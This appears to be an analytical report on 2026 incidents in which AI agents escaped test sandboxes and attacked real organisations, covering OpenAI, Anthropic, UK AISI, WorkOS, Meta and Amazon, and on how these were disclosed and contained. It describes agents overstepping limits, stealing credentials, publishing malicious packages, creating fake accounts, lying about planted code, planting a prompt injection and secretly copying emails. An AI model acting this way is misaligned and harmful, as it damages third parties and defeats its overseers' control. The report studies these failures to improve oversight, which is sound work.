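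Hugging Face had AI agents work through the log. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the days it would have taken by hand.

The safety filters of commercial AI models held up the work at first. Investigators had to show the models the attacker's actual commands, and the filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

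In this case, the filters obstructed the victim but not the attacker, because OpenAI had switched them off for its own agents. Such filters are still useful, and Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against them. OpenAI later let Hugging Face join its programme that gives security teams wider access to its models. A company without such an arrangement or a model of its own ready to use could lose time in the first hours of an attack.

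### Three accounts of one attack

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research released their 91-page analysis the same day. Including Hugging Face's timeline, outsiders now have three accounts to compare, more than for any of the earlier incidents.

Hugging Face could establish what the agents did on its own systems, and it published code and other evidence that specialists can examine. It could not read the agents' reasoning, so it had to guess at their purpose, which it took to be stealing the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning, found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

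OpenAI's report covers the longest period, from April to July, and is the only one of the three that describes the company's response. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine that response or the planned repairs, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. So no outsider has published an examination of why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, or why OpenAI restarted it on 7 July. These are probably the most important questions for preventing a repetition, and the only available answers come from OpenAI.

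The outside researchers could examine only a short period, and sources disagree about its length. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and a summary by Wijk and colleagues both give it as 7 to 13 July. In their full analysis, Wijk and colleagues write that the period OpenAI set began on 26 June. The difference matters little because hardly any of the transcripts predate 7 July. Neither period includes the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

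OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' analysis. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the researchers' private report had more than a hundred. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some drafting decisions.

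Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, argue that three people could not investigate the attack properly in six days. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read much of the material, and the investigators had no access to the research model that ran most of the agents. Above all, the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

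These criticisms seem right, and the history of the visits supports them. OpenAI had planned for two days at the end of July, then invited the researchers back twice, and gave them a much more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, in mid-August. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what had happened then "shifted greatly". If they had published after the first visit, as the original plan would have allowed, they might have got the main story wrong. But OpenAI did invite them back, and it didn't stop them from contradicting its explanation of the agents' motive.

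Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report contains no code, none of the example agent messages that OpenAI had shown at the Black Hat conference, and no prompt, the text that gave the agents their task. The criticism about the messages is only partly fair, because OpenAI quoted a number of agents' messages in a blog post the same day. The missing prompt is more serious, because without it outsiders can't tell whether the agents ignored an instruction to attack only their assigned program or never received one. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the prompt.

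OpenAI relies mainly on CrowdStrike to answer doubts about its own account. In a 29 July update, OpenAI said the security firm had been helping since the early days to validate its understanding of what the models did in both companies' networks and how others were affected. That work includes areas the METR and Redwood researchers were not allowed to examine. But OpenAI's lawyers enlisted CrowdStrike to assist them, and OpenAI doesn't say in its report which findings CrowdStrike confirmed. As with Mandiant's work for Salesloft, only the client has described the result.

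Some details can be checked elsewhere. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's Artifactory release notes credit OpenAI for eight vulnerabilities.

### What changed between OpenAI's statements

OpenAI labelled its 21 July announcement as preliminary and later revised several parts of it. The announcement described the second model in the attack as "pre-release" and "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, OpenAI called the model a research prototype that it had never intended to release, and by 26 August it was describing the model as "comparable in scale" to Sol. OpenAI also changed its account of the escape. In July, it wrote that the models had moved through its research network until they reached a machine with internet access. According to the August report, the models made their requests through the package server itself, and the attacks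 on OpenAI's other systems did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Corrections like these are normal in an investigation. OpenAI dated its updates and left the original text below them, so readers can see what changed. AWS did not do this with its bulletin on Amazon Q.

OpenAI's omissions are harder to excuse. None of its written statements in July mentioned that agents had taken over the same package server in June, or that the company had restarted the evaluations after discovering this. Early confusion doesn't explain the omissions, because OpenAI had opened a security incident on 5 July and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. It made the earlier events public on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat conference. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) had contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's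 short update.

One of those seven points was that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This was accurate but incomplete, because the model behind the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI explains in its August report that the two models differed in the later stages of their training, which shape much of a model's behaviour. Even so, the July update would have left readers less concerned than they should have been.

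### The pauses

OpenAI took longer to stop the research model than to stop the evaluation. By 23 July, its staff had reported shutting down all work with the model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut it down. OpenAI apparently had no complete list of where these models were running.

In August, OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported on 18 August. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). It used the time to strengthen and test its research systems. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

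On 20 September, less than a month after the large run resumed, another agent escaped its network limits during a training run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent got past a filter on internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and on 25 September it announced a wider pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models.

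The length of this second pause is unconfirmed. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports an allegation by California's attorney general that it lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Five days might be enough to close a single gap in a filter, but it is very little time to establish that no similar gap remains, especially since the August pause had not prevented this one.

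### Incidents that came to light later

Around the time of the September pause, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways and accessed some of their data (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet during training and evaluation (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026).

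In a more sensitive case, agents reportedly got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI reportedly learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. This fits two other reports. Inc. Russia says the lawsuit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November mentions Australian government sites, and Infobae writes that agents got into a foreign government's databases containing health information.

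These dates are less well supported than those of the July attack, and OpenAI didn't mention the portal in its August publications. If the dates are right, the Australian government heard about the intrusion twelve weeks after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI did. Hugging Face, by contrast, heard within hours of OpenAI finding its credentials. A government can't check its logs for a breach it doesn't know about, and it may have deleted them by the time it finds out.

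The number of incidents in the lawsuit is much higher than OpenAI's early statements suggested. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote of a "small number of cases" in which agents had used exposed credentials on other services, including four accounts in the Hugging Face attack and a few in other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else of comparable severity. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and Infobae reports that only 27 of these cases had been made public. OpenAI's statement and Bonta's may both be true, since a loss of control need not involve a stolen credential or serious harm. But outsiders can't judge how severe the undisclosed cases were without descriptions of them.

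OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had published a detailed technical report, arranged an independent one and notified the affected organizations. He said the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. METR has some evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But problems at other companies don't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and no court has yet ruled on whether they were.

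OpenAI's disclosure of 18 November describes a much milder event. On 17 October, an internal research model in a training run had to write a document about health and fitness priorities. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, the agent's working memory filled up partway through, and it replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. The summary was correct, but the agent then looked for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it didn't find one, it assumed that a colleague had reset the environment, and wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorized address.

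The agent called the recipient an "attacker" in its reasoning. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, adds that the agent carried on after seeing its real task again. The scripts never ran and no email was sent. OpenAI's automatic monitoring detected the case.

OpenAI attributed the July attack to persistent agents getting stuck on impossible tasks. That doesn't explain this incident, because copying emails wouldn't have helped this agent overcome any obstacle. OpenAI now plans to train agents to stop when a task is impossible, but that probably wouldn't have prevented this incident.

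### Failed containment or better detection?

A growing list of incidents could mean that OpenAI's agents are escaping more often, or that OpenAI is noticing more of the escapes. Suppose agents escape 100 times in one month and the monitors catch 10, then agents escape 40 times in a later month and the monitors catch 30. Known incidents would triple even though escapes fell by more than half.

The Medicare entry happened before the July attack, so its discovery in August shows that OpenAI was searching its old records more thoroughly, not that its new controls had failed. The escape of 20 September happened after OpenAI had announced stricter network limits and resumed training, so it does show a failure of containment, though OpenAI seems to have caught it much faster than the July attack. In October, the monitors worked and nothing left the training environment. That is a good sign about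 detection, but it reveals little about the network limits, because the agent never tested them.

OpenAI's detection has clearly improved since Hugging Face had to find OpenAI's agents for it, but it is much less certain that containment has improved.

OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing, for each of the 80 or more cases, when it happened, when and how OpenAI found out, and which safeguards were in force. It would also need to say how many agents it was running, because 20 escapes in a thousand runs are far worse than 20 in a million. The best comparison would apply the same monitor to logs from before and after the repairs, so that a change in the monitor could not affect the count. OpenAI has already done something similar by searching past training runs with its improved monitors and publishing charts of how often agents had probed their surroundings over the course of one run.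 To learn how much the monitors miss, staff could stage violations and count how many raise an alert.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. METR had asked for much of this after its July investigation. But Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, according to Inc. Russia. If the agreed periods leave out June or September, the comparison will not be possible.

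OpenAI has ended the July access and removed the package server from its sandboxes. But it has not shown that it replaced all 956 secrets or identified everything its agents reached, so the incident cannot be considered fully contained on the public evidence. Three accounts explain most of the July attack, and they can be partly checked against one another. Most of the other incidents in California's count remain unexplained.

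## Test agents that reached outside companies: Anthropic, Meta, Google and WorkOS

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. OpenAI's agents had to break through working controls to reach the internet, but Anthropic's test machines already had a live connection that nobody running the tests knew about.

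The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access. They set no limits on where it could look for the flag, presumably because limits seemed unnecessary on a sealed network.

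An agent that believes such instructions has good reason to treat every machine it can reach as part of the test, since it thinks it has no internet access. It won't recognize the mistake from the target's appearance, because test builders make their fictional companies realistic. Since its task is to break in, the agent will attack a real company believing it is doing what it was asked.

### When the targets looked real

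Anthropic found break-ins in six test runs, four of them against the same organization. Three models carried out the break-ins, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had trouble reaching its fictional target. The testing company Irregular had given the target a name that happened to match a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude found the real company online and attacked it, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact of the three incidents. Claude's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but this never made it stop.

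Claude Mythos 5 did its damage through PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Inside the exercise, it found a fictional company's instructions for new developers, which told them to install a package that didn't exist. Claude published a malicious package under that name, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early on, it noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the worry, partly because the system's date was in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. (A model learns from text collected before its release, so the true date can look wrong to it.)

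Claude needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free number, tried several ways of getting money for a paid one, and then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test.

The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. The package copied the scanner's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into that company's systems.

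The newest model, an internal research model, also failed to reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic attributes the incidents more to a badly configured test than to a fault in the models' aims, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This explanation fits the newest model well but Opus 4.7 less well. A false belief explains why Opus 4.7 started the attack, but not why it continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning for only two of the four runs.

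It also describes the newest model's decision to stop as somewhat encouraging, but acknowledges that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios, and the newest one broke into a company before it had doubts.

### The check that nobody made

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular for the open connection. Either company could have found the connection before the tests by trying to load a public web page from one of the machines. Cline's staff had made a similar mistake with their npm token. Anthropic also says watching the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. The earliest incidents date from April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months.

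OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start reviewing old transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding suspicious transcripts, and by 24 July it had identified all three incidents. The review covered 141,006 runs. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations. The two organizations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

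It also notified PyPI, but it doesn't mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package or say what the package did there. Those systems matter for establishing the extent of the incident, because a machine's credentials can be exposed even if Claude never used them.

The tests ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its public products, though the models kept their safety training. Anthropic says the product safeguards would have blocked the attacks. On 31 August, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a temporary halt in AI training, which could suggest that all training stopped. In its July post, Anthropic set no conditions for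 restarting the evaluations.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, so the count from the July review was not final. Anthropic had also been discussing an outside review with METR, which would get all the transcripts and some access to the models. That would give METR a better starting point than it had at OpenAI.

### Irregular, Meta and Google

Irregular builds security tests and helps AI companies run them. It was also named in a case at Meta in August and in one at Google. Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that its agents had entered the systems of three companies in May.

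Anthropic says Irregular didn't know about the open connection either. Irregular helped with the review and began its own investigation. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible way to get the repairs done, but it doesn't tell other customers which company was supposed to close the connection and which was supposed to check.

A company that supplies test environments to several AI developers is in a similar position to Drift, whose stolen tokens gave access to many customers at once. A mistake in an environment that several developers use could let agents from all of them get out. The same supplier was named in several cases, but that doesn't prove that the same mistake caused them. To establish that, each developer would have to publish how its test machines became connected.

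Anthropic and Google disclosed their cases in very different ways, but the public waited a similar time for both. Anthropic published its account on its own initiative six days after identifying the incidents, but at least three months after the earliest one. Google confirmed its case at least three months after its agents entered the three companies. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports on 59 public incidents, collected by the security company Manifold, in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. Both companies took longer than the median of 70 days from the first action to disclosure. The true median is probably longer, because the collection can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed.

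A company that discloses an incident on its own initiative can warn the victims first and publish details that outsiders wouldn't know to ask about. For example, nobody outside Anthropic would have known to ask why Opus 4.7 continued its attack after its reasoning showed it had recognised a real system. A company that responds to a journalist may address only what the journalist has already found out. But a press report gives the public an account the company didn't write, as happened with Amazon Q. Neither kind of disclosure shows when the victims were told, so Google could have told the three companies privately long before September.

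Manifold found that the root cause was fully disclosed in only 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version in 12%. Anthropic explained the cause more fully than most, and it named two of its three models.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) is an account from the target of an attack. It describes three events in October, during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff, but did not get access to private data.

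### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Anthropic's agents had internet access by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents access, and some of them still attacked third parties.

From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. It was comparing an existing cyber range (a network built to imitate a real one) with a new one, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The agents had live internet access so they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. AISI also had the models' cyber filters switched off, for the same reason as OpenAI. It ran the agents in virtual machines to isolate them from its other systems, but this did not protect people elsewhere on the internet.

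AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this isn't the chance that an agent will attack a stranger in ordinary use, where users don't usually tell it to break into a network and its filters are normally on. *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) also reports that AISI has no clear sign of the same behaviour outside testing.

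The figure isn't a good estimate for any one model under test conditions either, because it averages over seven models whose behavior differed widely. Five took none of the 19 actions. Sol took two, which can account for at most two of the ten runs, so Mythos 5 must have taken some in at least eight. If AISI had divided the runs evenly, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have acted outside its limits in nearly half of its runs. The division may have been uneven, so this is only an illustration.

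In the most serious case, Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for targets because keywords and internet addresses happened to match. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the agent then created several fake GitHub accounts and proposed a change to an open-source project that hid malicious code in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. It used one fake account to vouch for the change and emailed the developers, pressing them to accept it. When another GitHub user called the change malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing, then swapped in a new version of the code while claiming to have corrected an accident. It also planted a prompt injection for any AI coding assistant that might review the change. The developer refused the change.

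In another run, an agent left its GitHub credentials in public for other agents taking the same test. Agents in later runs found and used them, according to Business Standard. As at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes cooperated through a shared place, here a public website.

Mythos 5 also considered whether its surroundings were real. In Anthropic's test, it had decided that the date of 2026 was fake. In AISI's, it reasoned that the year was probably right and GitHub was real, but apparently still concluded that the two developers were part of the exercise. Anthropic suggests that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly listed the systems it was allowed to attack. Such a list would be better than only telling the agent whether it has internet access, since an agent can recognize that the network is real and still think the people on it are part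 of the test. But the list would work only if the agent obeyed it, while limits on outbound access don't depend on obedience.

The AISI runs began the day after Anthropic identified Mythos 5's attack through PyPI and ended two days before Anthropic made it public. Anthropic's post doesn't list AISI among the parties it notified. A private warning to everyone testing the same model might have led AISI to watch its runs more closely, though OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July already gave it some reason to.

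AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, after an agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the tests, which had been running since 25 July, and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of noticing it. An agent that didn't use Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), says the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm. Business Standard adds that some actions had a limited real-world effect. Both can be true if "harm" means a successful attack, since real people still had to deal with the agent's messages. According to iTnews, AISI has since scanned about 40,000 past transcripts and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests.

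### WorkOS: a researcher's agent in the sales records

An agent that belonged to neither an AI developer nor a testing institute entered WorkOS, which sells login and user-management software to other companies. On 30 October, WorkOS staff discovered that someone had copied large numbers of records from an internal application used by its sales teams.

WorkOS said in its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), that the intruder had used an AI-assisted attack tool, and it referred readers to reports about such tools in real intrusions. A security researcher who had been running benchmark tests with ARTEX then came forward. In ARTEX, a user sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out an attack. During the researcher's tests, the agent had left its test environment.

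WorkOS had good reason to suspect an attacker. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes how criminals and state-linked groups adopted ARTEX soon after its publication on 26 July. Its author later withdrew the source code, but people had already made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub. A victim that finds an ARTEX agent in its logs can't easily tell whether the person who started it meant harm.

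The researcher gave WorkOS timestamps, details of the agent's requests and other evidence. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm compared these with the company's logs and confirmed that the researcher's agent was responsible, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). WorkOS also reports that the researcher confirmed deleting all the data and sharing none of it. The evidence for this is weaker, because a company's logs can show that data left but not what happened to it on someone else's computer.

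The agent took business contact details, account histories, product usage information, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations. In the update, WorkOS added that a limited number of support messages contained the email addresses of its customers' own users. The forensics firm supported WorkOS's finding that the incident affected only sales and support data.

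WorkOS openly admits its own failings. The application was reachable from the internet when it should not have been, and it accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines. Nothing limited how fast a user could request records, so the agent could copy them in bulk. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with better protections, but not this one. The agent therefore needed no advanced technique to get in, and a person with the same aim could have done it by hand.

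WorkOS's monitoring also failed to alert staff in time. The agent first got in on 25 October, and an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system on 30 October, after the bulk copying had finished. WorkOS then removed public access to the application and, by the next day, had revoked or replaced the credentials for connected services. It began notifying customers on 2 November. It has since blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools and now uses ARTEX to look for weaknesses in its own systems, according to Help Net Security.

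The public still doesn't know how the agent got out of the researcher's test environment, as Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) points out. WorkOS calls it an escape, which could mean that the agent broke through a barrier, as OpenAI's did, or found an open connection, as Anthropic's did. Other researchers who use ARTEX would need different precautions in each case.

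Anthropic stopped its tests, but its July account does not show that the incidents were fully contained, because one victim had not been reached and the effect on most of the 15 systems was unclear. Anthropic's three incidents are largely explained, although the exact dates of the break-ins and most of the transcripts were not public. The basic facts of the Meta and Google cases do not show that either incident is contained or explain what caused it.

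AISI appears to have contained its incident on 28 July. Its published technical report explains the incident well and includes extracts from the agents' reasoning. WorkOS has largely contained its breach, though it has only the researcher's word that the data is gone. What happened on WorkOS's side has been explained, but there is no explanation yet of what happened on the researcher's side.

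## Meta and Amazon: internal agents with employees' permissions

Two incidents at Meta and Amazon began with ordinary office work, whereas the test agents that broke into outside companies had been told to attack something. An engineer at Meta wanted help with a colleague's technical question, and engineers at Amazon wanted to fix a fault in a cloud service. Both companies build their own agents and let employees use them on internal systems. Much of what is known about the incidents comes from journalists who saw internal documents or spoke to unnamed employees.

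### Meta: wrong advice on a forum

The Information was the first to report the Meta incident, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (March 2026), which drew on internal messages and an incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

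The advice was wrong. According to Gupta's *Meta AI agent goes rogue, leaks sensitive company and user data*, the employee who had asked the question followed it and exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the exposure lasted nearly two hours and that Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale.

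Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson Tracy Clayton later gave The Verge more detail, which NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reproduces. Clayton said the employee knew that a bot had written the answer, because it was labelled in a footer and the employee's own reply showed it. Clayton also said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Meta has therefore confirmed that the agent answered and that an engineer acted on the answer. The Information reported the missing approval, the two hours and the severity rating.

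Meta's assurance doesn't cover company data, and "mishandled" presumably means that nobody misused the data, since showing it to the wrong staff is already a kind of mishandling. The Decoder attributes the statement that there was no evidence of misuse to Meta's spokesperson, but Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* attributes it to an unnamed source. Logs covering two hours of activity on known systems should be fairly easy to search, but Meta didn't mention a search in its reported statements.

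Engadget adds that Meta's internal report listed other issues that contributed to the exposure, but doesn't specify them. These may matter more for prevention than the agent does. One wrong answer on a forum shouldn't be enough to expose sensitive data to unauthorized staff. The employee evidently had enough access to make the change alone, and nothing stopped it in time.

The agent needed only the ability to post a message. Barring it from user data wouldn't have prevented the exposure, because a person with access made the change. If the agent had asked before posting, the engineer could have read the answer first, though they might not have spotted the mistake either.

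### Amazon: an outage in a cost-reporting service

Amazon confirms that some AWS customers in mainland China lost the use of Cost Explorer, which shows them what they spend on AWS, in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported in February 2026, citing four unnamed people, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. They said Kiro decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the cloud resources it was working on.

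Amazon published a reply blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says a role, AWS's term for a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, was set up wrongly. The interruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 data-centre regions. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem.

Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted or what Kiro did. It flatly rejected another part of the newspaper's report, so its silence on the 13 hours and the deletion makes the newspaper's claims about them a little more likely to be right.

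Amazon rejected the Financial Times's account of a second outage. Employees had told the newspaper that Amazon Q Developer, the assistant that an intruder had tampered with in July, was involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon at first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. A second incident therefore seems to have occurred, and the disagreement is about which part of the company it affected. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* attributes both outages to Kiro, but the Financial Times did not report that.

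The Kiro incident was a loss of service, not a theft of data, and none of the reports mentions an intruder. It was also small compared with an AWS outage two months earlier, which lasted 15 hours and took many companies' apps and websites, including ChatGPT, offline.

It still matters for containment, because permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whatever causes it. A role that lets an agent delete a live environment by mistake would also let it do so on an intruder's instructions. If the same role can read customer records, an intruder who controls the agent can read them too. Amazon was fortunate to learn about the misconfigured role from an outage in a minor service.

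### Whose error was it?

Both companies blame a person. Amazon says the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Clayton said the exposure at Meta would not have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". They are partly right, because an engineer with an overly broad role can cause the same outage as Kiro by typing the wrong command, and a colleague could have posted the same bad advice at Meta. If the companies are right, they should correct their permissions, and it hardly matters that an AI was involved.

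Gizmodo replies that a person could have made Amazon's error, but an agent actually made it. That is true, but one outage can't show whether agents make such errors more often than people do. A better objection is that permissions safe enough for a person may not be safe for an agent. When a company gives an engineer broad access, it relies on the engineer working at human speed, hesitating before deleting something customers use, and expecting to answer for the result, none of which it can assume about an agent.

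Agents that make changes faster than people will make more mistakes per day, even if they are no more careless. Suppose an engineer makes 20 changes a day to live systems and an agent makes 200, and each change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a destructive mistake. On average, the engineer will cause one such mistake every 500 working days and the agent one every 50. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it didn't say how it had counted. In this example, mistakes are equally common per change but ten times as common per day with the agent. Amazon also wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, so the number of changes made with AI is probably growing. The security expert Olejnik told Fortune (2026) that he accepts AI tools will spread but objects to "speed for its own sake".

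A fast agent also leaves people less time to step in. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm with her before doing anything. It started deleting her inbox anyway. Gupta quotes her as saying she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

It is harder to judge whether Kiro acted unpredictably. Engineers often delete and rebuild test environments because this can be quicker than finding the fault, so the deletion was not necessarily reckless. The Financial Times' sources don't say what problem Kiro was meant to solve, or whether it had information showing that customers depended on this environment. A person with the same information might also have deleted it.

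The evidence about the agents' permissions is less favorable to Amazon. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions. They also said that the engineers in both incidents did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon's comparison with "manual action" fails if an engineer typing the same commands would have needed approval, because Kiro would then have bypassed a check that applied to people. The comparison holds if the misconfigured role had removed the check for everyone. The published accounts don't establish which happened.

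Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". These are separate safeguards, because permissions determine which commands AWS will accept, while an authorization request lets a person see a command before it runs. "User error" is a fair description if the engineer read Kiro's plan to delete the environment and agreed to it. But if someone had switched the requests off, nobody reviewed the decision, which fits better with a senior AWS employee's remark to the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

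Even then, a person chose to leave the agent unattended. A person also always grants the permissions, so a company can call almost any agent's mistake a human error. That label may be accurate, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to change.

Amazon gave a more useful explanation of a different incident. In March 2026, after several outages of its shopping site, Amazon said that one had involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The incident at Meta was very similar. Amazon again blamed user error, but it also said that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The same is probably true of Meta's systems. People will sometimes follow bad advice, whether from an agent or a colleague, but a company can limit how much one employee's mistake exposes.

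Amazon may have been less certain about the shopping outages internally than it was in public. A briefing note for a meeting about them listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as a contributing factor, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC found someone had deleted the reference to AI's role before the meeting. Whoever deleted it may have been correcting a mistake or trying to avoid embarrassment. Amazon says that only one of the outages involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

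### What would settle it

The most useful evidence about the December outage would be the record of Kiro's session, including the task, its plan, the commands it ran and any requests for authorization. Amazon would also need to publish what the role was supposed to permit, what it did permit, and whether an engineer using the role by hand would have needed a colleague's approval.

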